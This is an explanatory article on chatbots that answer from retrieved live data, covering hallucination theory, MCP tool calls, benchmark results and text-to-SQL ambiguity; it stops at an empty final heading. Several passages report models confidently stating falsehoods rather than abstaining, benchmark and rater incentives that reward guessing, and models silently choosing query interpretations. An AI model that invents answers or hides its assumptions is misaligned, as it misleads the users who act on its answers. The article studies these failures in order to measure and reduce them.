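# Chatbots that answer from live data: how retrieval reduces invented facts and where it still fails

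## How a chatbot answers from live data

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It learns to do this by training on an enormous body of text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The model's *parametric knowledge* is whatever it can recall from those weights without looking anything up. A chatbot is a language model with a conversational interface.

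Many ordinary questions are about values that past text cannot supply, such as the air quality outside, a patient's latest blood result or last month's inflation. So that a chatbot can answer them, developers connect its model to *live data*, which software fetches from a sensor, database or service when the user asks. The software puts this data in the model's *context*, which is all the text the model can read while producing an answer. Fetching outside material and putting it in the context first is called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a name from a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues. Developers hope that *grounding*, which means tying the statements in an answer to supplied data, will reduce *hallucination*, meaning statements that are false or unsupported by the available evidence.

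### Why recall fails for current measurements

A model's weights stop changing when training ends, so every model has a *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which its training data contain nothing. Developers usually publish a single date, but other ways of finding the cutoff can give different ones. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists three versions for a range of models: the developer's figure, the model's answer, and an estimate from testing. For Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic gave January 2025 and the model gave April 2024, while testing found breaks in its knowledge at February 2023 and December 2024. The cutoff can also differ by subject. *Dated Data* (2024) describes someone taking tax advice from a model whose advertised cutoff is 2023 but whose knowledge of the tax code stops at 2022. One cause is that the date of a web crawl doesn't reliably show how old its pages are.

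A more recent training cutoff would not help much with measurements, though. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives the made-up example of a model that puts the Bank of Canada's policy rate at 4.25% when the central bank's latest figure is 5.00%. A policy rate appears in thousands of news articles, so a model will have learned some value for it, but a particular patient's potassium level sits in one hospital database and was probably never in any training set. This morning's reading from a pollution monitor did not exist when training ended.

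There is a theorem about facts of this kind. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, study facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, where learning a thousand of them is no help with the next. They consider a model straight out of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to imitate text. They prove that, with probability of at least 99%, its error rate satisfies

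$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

N is the number of training examples, and sr is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an answer. |E_c| is the number of wrong answers available for question c (364 for a birthday), and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the frequencies in its training data. With plenty of data and a well-calibrated model, the last three terms are small. So if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in training, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of one-off facts matters because it estimates how much the training sample missed altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The theorem assumes that questions in use resemble those in training, so it does not strictly cover tomorrow's sensor readings. But none of those readings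 are in the training data, so the model has even less to go on than it does for a fact it saw once.

The model can still decline to answer instead of giving a false one. This is called *abstention*, and it is the right response when the data are missing or insufficient, but models often fail to do it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

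"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models keep inventing facts because developers tune them to do well on tests, and most tests reward guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining however small p is. Of ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The paper proposes announcing a penalty of t/(1−t) points for each error, so that answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points.

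*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later article with the same argument, measures the incentive in an experiment. GPT-5 answered 49% of 4,326 factual questions correctly. When the researchers had it answer each question twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent, accuracy dropped to 42%, so a leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank the cautious version lower. But the article's penalised scores imply that wrong answers also fell, from about 44% of questions to about 14%. Human feedback can create a similar incentive. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people whose ratings guide later training often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

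Retrieval supplies missing facts but doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing, guessing still scores better than admitting ignorance. They also describe a system that would never hallucinate because it answers only from a database of questions and answers or a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. A chatbot with live data has a similar source of answers, but it can still hallucinate because it also holds open-ended conversations.

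### One question, step by step

Take an invented case. At 07:20 a user in a town named Eastbrook asks a chatbot whether it is a good morning for a run. The chatbot's developer has connected it to an air-quality service and has put a short guidance note in the context, which advises against hard outdoor exercise when fine particles exceed 35 micrograms per cubic metre. (The limit, like everything else here, is for the example only.)

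1. The context already holds a description of a tool named `get_air_quality`, which takes a place and a pollutant.
2. The model writes a *tool call*, a structured request that ordinary software runs and that returns data or performs an action. This one names the tool and fills in "Eastbrook" and "PM2.5", the usual label for particles up to 2.5 micrometres across. The user mentioned neither particles nor pollution, so the step from "a run" to "PM2.5" is the model's contribution.
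3. The software sends the request to the air-quality service, which returns this record:

```json
{
  "pollutant": "PM2.5",
  "value": 41,
  "unit": "µg/m³",
  "averaging_period": "1 hour",
  "station": "Eastbrook Park",
  "observed_at": "2026-12-04T07:00:00Z"
}
```

4. The software adds the record to the context, and the model writes its answer: at 07:00 the Eastbrook Park station measured 41 µg/m³ of fine particles, averaged over an hour. This is above the limit in the guidance, so exercising indoors would be the better choice for now.

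The model reads a few lines of text supplied by another program and has no direct access to the sensor in Eastbrook. The number 41 is of little use alone. A user needs the unit to compare it with a limit, and the station and time to tell whether it describes the air they are about to breathe.

The first part of the answer restates the record, and the second is an inference that depends on a limit from the guidance note. If the developer had left the note out, the model would have had to recall a limit from its weights, and the answer would still have looked fully grounded. A system's answers can serve as *decision support*, meaning help for a person choosing what to do, only if both parts are sound.

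### Four ways to get the value into the context

In the simplest design, software inserts the latest readings into the context every time, whether or not the user asks about them, so the model doesn't choose what to look up. This suits a narrow job such as a display for one building's sensors, where the developer can list in advance every value that matters. It scales badly because each extra reading takes up room in the context. The model also has no data to answer questions about yesterday or the next town.

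Most people use "RAG" to mean a design that searches a text index. Software cuts documents into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves the passages closest to the question. This works well for finding the paragraph of health guidance about exercise. It works less well for readings, because two daily bulletins from the same station use almost identical words. Comparing meanings therefore does little to help the software pick today's bulletin over last Tuesday's.

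With tool calls, as in the Eastbrook example, the developer writes a function for each kind of request, and the model chooses which function to call and what inputs to give it. The code that fetches the data is ordinary and testable, but the model may still fail to call the function or call it with the wrong place.

In the most flexible design, the model writes its own database query, usually in SQL. It could then answer a question that no developer foresaw, such as which weekday mornings had the cleanest air this autumn. But a query can run without error and still compute something other than what the user wanted. *Turning a question into the right query* covers this problem.

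A chatbot can combine these designs. A sensible assistant for runners might insert the date and the user's town automatically, search an index for guidance, and call a tool for the reading. Chatbots often send database queries through tool calls. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a tool that takes a region and the SQL query to run there.

### What the Model Context Protocol standardises

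That sample belongs to the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard that lets models discover and call outside tools and data sources. Its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the announcement of its July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Any chatbot that supports the standard can work with a source that offers an MCP server. The sources need not be documents. oneM2M's *Architecture Overview* lists databases and platforms for networked sensors among the systems that AI agents can reach this way. Google opened its large collection of public statistics through an MCP server in September 2025. *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* (Shah, 2025) presents this as a way to reduce hallucination but gives no measurements.

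Under the standard, the chatbot's software requests a list of tools from a server, which returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally specifies the inputs it accepts. To call a tool, the software sends the tool's name and inputs. If the server needs more information, such as the user's town, it can request it, and the software repeats the call with the answer attached. If an input is invalid, the server can return an error message that the model can act on, perhaps by retrying with a corrected date. If a tool also has an output schema, the server must return data that match it, and the receiving software should check that they do.

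That last check tests the format of the data, not its accuracy. Model Context Protocol illustrates it with a weather tool whose output schema requires a temperature, a description of conditions and a humidity. The sample reply, 22.5 degrees, "Partly cloudy" and 65%, passes. It would also pass if the thermometer were broken or the reading were a week old. The sample has no field for the time or place of the measurement, so a model could not detect either problem from that reply alone. A developer can require such fields, as the Eastbrook record does, and software can then reject a record that lacks them, but requiring a time stamp does not ensure that it is correct.

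By design, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) "focuses solely on the protocol for context exchange" and leaves the use of that context to the application (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The protocol also cannot enforce its own principles on consent, privacy and tool safety, according to its general specification. Whoever builds the chatbot has to decide which servers to trust.

### Faithful answers and true answers

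Suppose dust has clogged the sensor at Eastbrook Park. Smoke from a wildfire has pushed the real concentration to 90 µg/m³, but the sensor keeps sending 8. The tool returns 8 with the correct unit, the correct station and a timestamp twenty minutes old. The user reads in the model's reply that the station measured 8 µg/m³ at 07:00, well under the limit, and that it is a good morning for a run.

The chatbot has repeated its data exactly, so its answer has full *faithfulness*, which is agreement with the retrieved data whether or not the data are true. But the answer lacks *factual accuracy*, which is agreement with the world, and the user goes running in smoke. Checking the answer against the record would not reveal the error, because the two match. Finding it requires information from outside the record, such as a reading from a second station nearby.

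An answer can also be true but unfaithful to its source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics in Cape Town. Asked where the games took place according to the document, a model answers Paris. A person might welcome the correction, but the same behavior is dangerous in a system that handles measurements. A model that replaces a surprising reading with a more plausible remembered value will sometimes be right, but it will discard exactly the readings that ought to change a decision.

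Researchers disagree about which of these failures count as "hallucination". *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the term widened from text without support in its source to text that is wrong about the world. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) accepts both senses, calling them faithfulness hallucinations and factuality hallucinations. Bang and colleagues want to keep factual error separate. They consider a model out of date, not hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics because its training ended in 2023. Their practical argument is persuasive, since the two problems need different repairs. Extra data can fix an outdated answer, but it doesn't stop a model from misreporting the data it already has. The wide sense is still more useful to someone relying on an answer, as long as anyone who claims to have reduced hallucination specifies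 which kind.

### The chain of steps

For the runner to get sound advice, four things have to go right. The model must request the right quantity for the right place and time (Q). The data that come back must be sound and current (D), the answer must report them correctly (R), and the advice must follow from them (I). The probability that all four succeed is

$$P(\text{all}) = P(Q)\times P(D \mid Q)\times P(R \mid Q, D)\times P(I \mid Q, D, R)$$

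The vertical bar means "given", so the second factor is the chance that the data are sound and current given that the query was right. Because each factor is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, the formula holds even when the steps depend on one another.

Suppose every factor is 95%, an illustrative figure rather than a measured one. Then 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 is about 0.81, so nearly one conversation in five goes wrong. A perfect reporting step would raise the total only to about 86%. To reach 95% overall, each step would need to succeed almost 99% of the time. A product can therefore have a high faithfulness score and still disappoint, because the score measures only R, not the other three factors.

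The product slightly understates the chatbot's reliability, since a failed step does not always spoil the advice. A query sent to the wrong station may return much the same reading, so the runner may still get good advice. The product also treats every failure alike, although a failure the software notices does far less harm than one it misses. If the service returns an empty record, the chatbot can withhold advice and explain that it has no reading, so the runner can check elsewhere. It cannot do this with the clogged sensor, which gives no sign that anything is wrong.

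## How much retrieval improves accuracy

To measure what retrieval adds, researchers first need to know what a chatbot does without it. Kalai and colleagues explained why a model might guess when it should abstain. The AA-Omniscience benchmark measures how often this happens, and the results vary widely between models.

### What models do when they don't know

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the test, which they built at the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. The models get no documents or tools, and are told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. A grading model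 marks 25 as partially correct, 28.0 as incorrect, and an admission of ignorance as not attempted.

Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct answers, partially correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions. The firm reports three figures:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a false answer instead of a partial one or none. Because correct answers are excluded, a model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the other ten falsely has a hallucination rate of 100%, although only a tenth of its answers are false.

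When OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra failed to answer a question correctly, it stated something false 59% of the time instead of declining to answer, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rate for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol was 55%. Both figures are from November 2026. Astra's rate was high even though its recall is second only to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Google's newest models at the end of October had much lower rates. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, against 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

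A model's accuracy minus its net score is the share of all questions it answered falsely. The table shows this share for four models, calculated from those results and the scores in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Figures marked "about" are also calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct answers | False answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% |
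| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4–5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | about 69% |

Among these four models, those that answer more questions correctly also guess more often. Argon is more cautious, but it leaves about half the questions without a full answer.

For live readings, the hallucination rate matters more than accuracy. No model's training data can contain this morning's particle concentration at Eastbrook Park, so c is zero apart from lucky guesses, and the rate becomes the share of all questions that get a false answer. If the models behaved as they do on the benchmark, then out of 100 such questions asked without live data, GPT-6.2 Astra would invent 59 readings and Argon four. They may well do better, because a question about current air quality more obviously needs a lookup than one about the heating value of coal coke. But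 the fifteenfold difference between two leading models suggests that the choice of model matters a good deal when a lookup fails.

A developer also can't assume that the next version will guess less. GPT-5, on its high setting, had a rate of 81% in Jackson and colleagues' results. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 92% for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Two months later, the rate rose to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis had replaced its question set in October to remove questions that had become too easy, but this doesn't explain the rise, because GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same on both sets.

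Models with similar overall scores can give false answers at different rates. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports net scores of 42 for Argon and 43 for GPT-6 Astra. Argon was right on 50% of questions and had a hallucination rate of 15%, so it gave false answers to 7 or 8% of all questions. Astra was right on 63% and gave false answers to about 19%. A developer who plans to connect a model to live data has reason to prefer Argon, because the fetched data can make up for its weaker recall.

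Jackson and colleagues similarly suggest that models like Claude 4.5 Haiku may suit work with tools because these models recognise when to look something up. Haiku, a small model, answered only 16% of their questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%. The researchers add that recall still matters, because a model with little knowledge may not understand a question's acronyms or setting well enough to search for the right thing, such as PM2.5 for the runner in Eastbrook.

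### DataGemma's two ways of fetching a statistic

In September 2024, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues at Google published *Knowing When to Ask*, a test of retrieval on public statistics. They connected language models to Data Commons, an open database run by Google that combines figures from the United Nations, census bureaus, health ministries and similar bodies under a common vocabulary. At the time it held more than 250 billion data points, though it had far more variables for the United States than for other rich countries, and fewer still for the rest of the world. The team built its models, called DataGemma, on the small open Gemma models. Those models are now long out of date, but the study is still useful because it reports separately on fetching the data, quoting them and drawing conclusions from them.

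Statistics are harder to look up than they seem. One of the team's examples, "Is California the biggest economy in the World?", requires comparing a state with countries that the question doesn't name. Another, about whether US states with a lot of coal-fired power also have high rates of a lung disease, requires two sets of figures for every state.

In one of the team's two designs, *retrieval interleaved generation*, the model writes its answer from memory and puts a short plain-English question next to each number, describing what the number should be. Software then tries to look the number up in Data Commons. It identifies the variable by searching for the closest meaning, finds the place by matching names, and uses text patterns to detect requests such as a ranking or a comparison. It builds the query by fitting these pieces into one of a fixed set of templates, such as "How many XX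 in YY". The user sees the model's number and the official one together, with the source. When asked whether the world's use of renewables had increased, the model gave an answer with official shares of 16.87% for 2000 and 18.71% for 2021.

The researchers had the model write its lookup questions in English because teaching it the codes for Data Commons' millions of variables and relations would have been expensive and might have damaged its other abilities. To train the model, they took about 400 answers that contained statistics, had the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro insert the lookup questions, and corrected the bad ones by hand.

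A weakness of interleaving is that the model writes its sentences before the official number arrives, and the number never enters the model's context. The user can therefore use the number more as a check on the answer than as a basis for it. If the model has written that a rate doubled and the official figures show a small rise, "doubled" stays in the text.

The team's other design was RAG. A small model, trained on 635 examples, breaks the user's question into simple ones of the form "What is this metric in this place?". The same kind of software as before converts these into queries, but this time Data Commons returns whole tables. Gemini 1.5 Pro then receives the original question and the tables, and writes the answer. The inputs averaged 38,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the longest was 348,000, because a question about countries can return rows for nearly 200 countries over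 many years.

The researchers wrote 101 test questions, 96 of them about public statistics. These included 22 complex questions, such as which counties with a median age over 40 have the highest asthma rates. The other five had nothing to do with statistics. One asked for a haiku about data, to check that the extra training had not harmed ordinary abilities.

### Interleaving: right more often, but not always

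The interleaved design came in two versions, built on Gemma models with 7 billion and 27 billion weights. In the test, Data Commons returned 366 statistics for the smaller model, and 57.7% of them correctly answered the user's question. The model's own numbers were correct in 4.9% of the same cases. For the larger model, Data Commons returned 114 statistics, of which 58.8% were correct, compared with 16.7% of the model's own numbers.

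This is a big improvement, but the very low baseline is partly a result of the team's own training. The 4.9% and 16.7% come from models that had already had the special training, which taught them to put more numbers in their answers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues think it also made the smaller model more prone to hallucination. A model without this training might have given fewer numbers and got a larger share of them right.

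The results also show that retrieval can introduce errors. With the smaller model, both the model's number and the official one were right in 2.2% of cases, and in another 2.7% only the model's was. With the larger model, only the model's number was right in 7.0% of cases. A chatbot that always replaced its own figure with the fetched one would have lost about ten correct answers with the smaller model and eight with the larger. It would have gained far more correct answers than it lost, but the share lost was greater for the larger model. This would be expected, since a model that gets more answers right without retrieval has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers that a bad lookup could replace.

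In most of the bad lookups, Data Commons returned a loosely related statistic, often because it had nothing closer. About 7% of the returned statistics were wrong because the model had asked an irrelevant question. Many other lookups returned nothing. The study reports that 23–24% of lookup questions got a response, but its own counts give higher percentages. The smaller model got 366 statistics from 793 lookups (46%), and the larger got 114 from 407 (28%). Either way, the 58% covers only the lookups that returned a statistic.

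### Why 99% overstates reliability

With RAG, 98.6% of the 210 statistics in the answers were accurate when the smaller model wrote the questions, and 98.9% of 190 were accurate when the larger one did. Gemini 1.5 Pro, answering the same 101 questions without any tables, made only 28 statistical claims, and 39% of them were accurate. The difference between 39% and 99% therefore compares answers that contained very different numbers of claims.

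But the 99% measures agreement with the retrieved data. Evaluators compared each number in an answer with that data, so a claim could pass even if the table held an outdated figure or one for the wrong variable. Radhakrishnan and colleagues call this factual accuracy, but in the terms used earlier it is faithfulness. The 39% must measure something else, because the model without tables had no retrieved data for evaluators to check its answers against.

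In the four-step chain from the previous section, the 99% is an estimate for the reporting step alone. The interleaving results give some idea of the errors it leaves out, because both designs turn plain questions into database queries the same way. When evaluators judged the fetched statistics against what the user had asked, 58% counted as accurate, a figure that depends on both the query and the data. The RAG tables may have been more relevant, since another model wrote the questions and a whole table is more likely than a single value to contain the right number.

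The 210 statistics also came from just 24 answers, almost nine per answer. At 98.6% accuracy, three of the statistics were wrong, and those three could have been in one answer or spread across two or three. So between 4% and 12.5% of the answers contained a wrong number, even if matching the table is enough to count as right. For a user who acts on an answer as a whole, that percentage matters more than the average over claims.

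Only 24 of the 101 answers used statistics from Data Commons with the smaller model, and 29 with the larger. These shares rise to 25% and 30% if the five questions that weren't about statistics are left out. The share of questions for which the system finds usable data is its *coverage*, and the 99% figure doesn't apply to the remaining questions. Among those, Data Commons lacked the relevant data in 38–43% of cases, and the question-writing model produced incomplete or wrong queries in 31–40%. In another 8–11%, the software fetched tables but Gemini didn't use them.

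Answers usually do more than quote numbers. The evaluators also marked "inferred claims", such as one country's figure being bigger than another's. With the smaller model, 71.9% of 82 inferences were accurate, compared with 76.4% of 123 with the larger. Some of the others were wrong, such as a top-five list that left out a country that belonged on it. Others went beyond the data, as when the model took a median age of 35 to indicate a large population of young professionals and families. The smaller model made more unsupported inferences, while the larger made more wrong ones.

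Faulty inferences were more common than they appear from the percentages. The smaller model drew 23 wrong or unsupported conclusions in the 24 answers that used the data, and the larger model drew 29 in 29. That is about one per answer on average, though they were presumably not spread evenly. Someone using such an answer to make a decision would have had good reason to trust the numbers more than the sentences around them.

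The retrieved tables were still useful. Their largest effect was on how often the model could give specific information. With the tables, the same model answering the same questions gave about 207 accurate statistics, up from 11, and the share of its answers that made statistical claims rose from 9% to 24–29%.

Raters who knew nothing of the project also preferred the interleaved answers to those of the ordinary model, in 62% of cases for the smaller model and 76% for the larger. They preferred the RAG answers that used the tables in 92% and 100% of cases. The team suspected that raters simply liked answers with statistics in them. About 42% of the interleaved statistics were not accurate, so the raters' preference is weak evidence that the answers were right. The researchers also acknowledged that they wrote the questions themselves and that their own team did most of the scoring.

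Shah's 2025 announcement of the Data Commons MCP server gave no accuracy figures, and the 2024 figures do not apply to it. A current model should write better lookup questions than a Gemma model trained on 635 examples, and it may draw fewer false conclusions from a table. But it cannot fetch a statistic that the database does not contain, and such gaps were one of the two largest causes of missing answers.

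### Memory, search and documents in the FACTS tests

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a later suite of tests, covers far more models, with results for fifteen published in December 2025. One part, Parametric, has 2,104 factual questions that a model must answer from memory. Search has 1,884 questions, and every model can use the same web search engine. In Grounding, the model receives a document and must carry out a task using only that document. A fourth part deals with images. The scores below are percentages, most with a margin of about two points either way.

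| Model | Parametric | Search | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 |
| Grok 4 | 58.6 | 75.3 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 | 58.3 |

The Search and Parametric columns use different questions, which the researchers selected in different ways, so subtracting a model's Parametric score from its Search score does not measure the benefit of retrieval. The difference is 52 points for GPT-5 mini and less than one point for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

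For Parametric, the team looked for questions that interest many users and have answers in Wikipedia, then kept only those that five open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) all got wrong from memory. A typical question is who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*. Most Search questions take several steps, such as finding the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers without being given their names. The team removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. For one subset, it also removed questions that Gemini could answer with search. Human writers produced another subset, with instructions to write questions that an earlier Gemini model would get wrong even with search.

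The difference between the two columns can't be used to measure the effect of retrieval, because the filters bias the comparison in opposite directions. Removing questions a model can answer from memory makes search look more valuable, while removing questions it can answer by searching makes search look less valuable. The filters also relied heavily on Gemini models, which may put that family at a disadvantage on Search.

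Comparing models within a column is safer. Across all fifteen models, Parametric (recall) scores range from 16% to 76%, while Search scores range from 60% to 84%. A model with poor recall can therefore still be quite good at search. For example, Claude 4.5 Opus is near the bottom of the table on Parametric but only a few points behind GPT-5 on Search.

In the Search results, models still gave false answers even when they could look things up. Claude 4.5 Opus answered 73.2% of the questions correctly and declined to answer 16.9%, which leaves about 10% wrong. Gemini 3 Pro was right more often but abstained less, and about 12% of its answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 hardly ever abstained and was wrong on almost a third of the questions, about three times Claude's rate, although both models used the same search engine.

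Grounding comes closest to the reporting step in a live-data chatbot, since the model already has the information in its context. Its scores aren't directly comparable to DataGemma's 99%, because a response fails in FACTS if even one claim lacks support in the document or if the response doesn't properly address the request. Suppose a long answer makes 30 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being supported. The chance that all 30 are supported is 0.99 to the power of 30, or about 74%. A Grounding score near 70% is therefore compatible with very accurate reporting of individual facts, even though about 30% of the responses failed.

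The Grounding scores are less certain than their margins suggest. Two language models act as judges, and in a check on 320 responses they agreed with human raters 76% and 72% of the time. About four in five of those responses were properly grounded, so a judge that approved every response would have agreed with the raters more often without catching any errors. Cheng and colleagues sensibly chose their judges by a measure that gives equal weight to spotting good and bad responses, but small differences between models' Grounding scores probably mean little.

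FACTS also doesn't cover fast-changing information, as Cheng and colleagues note. The Parametric questions concern facts that never change or that the question ties to a date. For Search, the team kept a question only if every human rater agreed that its answer was unlikely to change within five years. This keeps the answer key valid but excludes facts such as this morning's pollution reading and last month's inflation. The models in the December 2025 results are also several generations behind GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4.

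### The same questions, with and without retrieval

A fair test would ask the same model the same questions with and without retrieval, and grade both sets of answers the same way. It would also count the answers that retrieval makes worse, as the DataGemma interleaving results do, because an overall gain can hide quite a few of them.

Cheng and colleagues report one comparison close to this when describing how they built their Search questions. For the largest subset, they started from simple Wikipedia facts about obscure subjects, then replaced the subject of each question with an indirect description. "What is the birthplace of John Lennon" could become a question about the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse, so a model would first have to work out who that is. Before any filtering against models, Gemini models of the time got 30% of these questions right with search off and 38% with it on.

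The eight-point gain is much smaller than the gap between the FACTS columns suggests for most models. The questions were deliberately hard, and a search engine does little for a model that hasn't worked out what to search for. The models were also older. Newer ones probably gain more, since Gemini 3 Pro later reached 84% on the full Search set, but that figure has no matching score without search. The comparison does show that a model can still make most of its errors after it is given a search tool.

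In DataGemma's similar RAG test, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered the same 101 questions with and without tables. The benefit was large whenever the model received the right table, but for most questions it received no usable table. The two comparisons have consistent results. Retrieval helps a great deal when it gives the model the right data, and the average gain depends mostly on how often that happens. Neither comparison used hospital records or sensor readings, so the numbers themselves should not be applied to a chatbot that reports blood results.

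The average gain also depends on what the model does when it has no data, which brings back the guessing that AA-Omniscience measures. Let C be the coverage, A the accuracy of answers when the system finds data, and g the chance that the model gives a false answer when it doesn't. If the model always answers when it has data, the share of all questions that get a false answer is

$$F = C(1-A) + (1-C)\,g$$

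This example uses DataGemma's better coverage figure, 29%, and generously treats its 99% as accuracy about the world. For g, the rate of false answers when retrieval finds nothing, it uses the hallucination rates of two current models. These are only illustrative because they come from a different kind of question. F is the overall rate of false answers. With the same retrieval system, F is about 42% using GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59%, and about 3% using Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4%.

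Better coverage shrinks the difference between the two models but doesn't remove it. At 95% coverage, F is about 3.9% for the model that guesses and 1.2% for the cautious one. Three-quarters of the guessing model's false answers would then come from the 5% of questions for which the system found nothing.

The priorities change if the fetched data are poor. Suppose coverage is still 95%, but the data are right only 58% of the time, as in the interleaving test. About 40% of all questions would then get a false answer even if the model never guessed, and nearly all the remaining improvement would have to come from better queries and better data.

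## Turning a question into the right query

DataGemma left almost as many questions unanswered because of incomplete or wrong queries as because of gaps in its database. Those failures were visible because no statistic came back. A query that runs but returns the wrong number is harder to notice, and everyday questions can easily lead to one.

Suppose that just after one o'clock on 12 June, a parent in Eastbrook asks, "How bad was the air near the school this morning?" A query has to settle several things that the question leaves open:

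- The quantity could be fine particles, ozone, nitrogen dioxide or a combined index.
- The nearest station is Eastbrook Park, behind a row of trees, but a roadside station slightly further away may be closer to what the children breathed.
- "This morning" could start at midnight, at six, or when children leave for school. The database also stores times in UTC, which is an hour behind Eastbrook's clocks in June.
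- "How bad" could mean the average or the worst hour.
- The unit matters because 41 on an air-quality index and 41 µg/m³ of fine particles can describe very different air.

Say the model chooses fine particles at Eastbrook Park, from six until noon. The database holds these hourly averages, in µg/m³:

| Hour starting, local time | 06:00 | 07:00 | 08:00 | 09:00 | 10:00 | 11:00 | 12:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
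| PM2.5 | 18 | 34 | 62 | 33 | 19 | 14 | 9 |

Either of these queries would then look reasonable:

```sql
SELECT AVG(value) FROM readings
WHERE station = 'Eastbrook Park' AND pollutant = 'PM2.5'
  AND observed_at >= '2026-06-12T05:00:00Z'
  AND observed_at <  '2026-06-12T11:00:00Z';   -- returns 30

SELECT MAX(value) FROM readings
WHERE station = 'Eastbrook Park' AND pollutant = 'PM2.5'
  AND observed_at >= '2026-06-12T05:00:00Z'
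  AND observed_at <  '2026-06-12T11:00:00Z';   -- returns 62
```

The guidance note in the earlier example set a limit of 35, so one result is below it and the other is well above. If the model failed to account for the time difference and requested data for 06:00 to 12:00 UTC, the average would be 28.5, which is too close to 30 to look wrong. For a question about eight o'clock, the same error would return 33 instead of 62.

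### Choices that models make silently

Researchers call the task of turning a plain-language question into a database query *text-to-SQL*. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, study requests that, like the Eastbrook one, have two correct interpretations. In one of their examples, the request is for the average rental price per day of some films. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six, averaging the two daily prices gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average duration gives $1.50. Averages over several air-quality stations are ambiguous in the same way whenever one station has missed some hours.

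Such choices can change a published finding. Xu and colleagues mention an influential study of public debt that averaged growth within each country and then averaged the country figures, so a single high-debt year in one country had the same weight as a long run of them in another. The study put growth in high-debt countries at −0.1% a year. With corrected data and every year weighted equally, the figure was 2.2%.

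To test how models handle this, the researchers wrote sets of three requests that differed in only one choice. Two specified different interpretations, and the third left the choice open. The researchers ran 204 sets on two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, and two from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Even in sets where a model could compute both interpretations on request, it returned both for the open request only 15–58% of the time, depending on the model. In 38–70% of all sets, the models told the user that there was a choice.

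The prompt in these tests told the models to state their assumptions and give queries for other interpretations, so a chatbot without that instruction would probably mention fewer choices. But in 72–94% of the sets where a model omitted an interpretation, it computed that interpretation correctly when asked for it directly. A developer can therefore fix much of the problem by changing the procedure, without waiting for a better model.

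### Fixed functions or free queries

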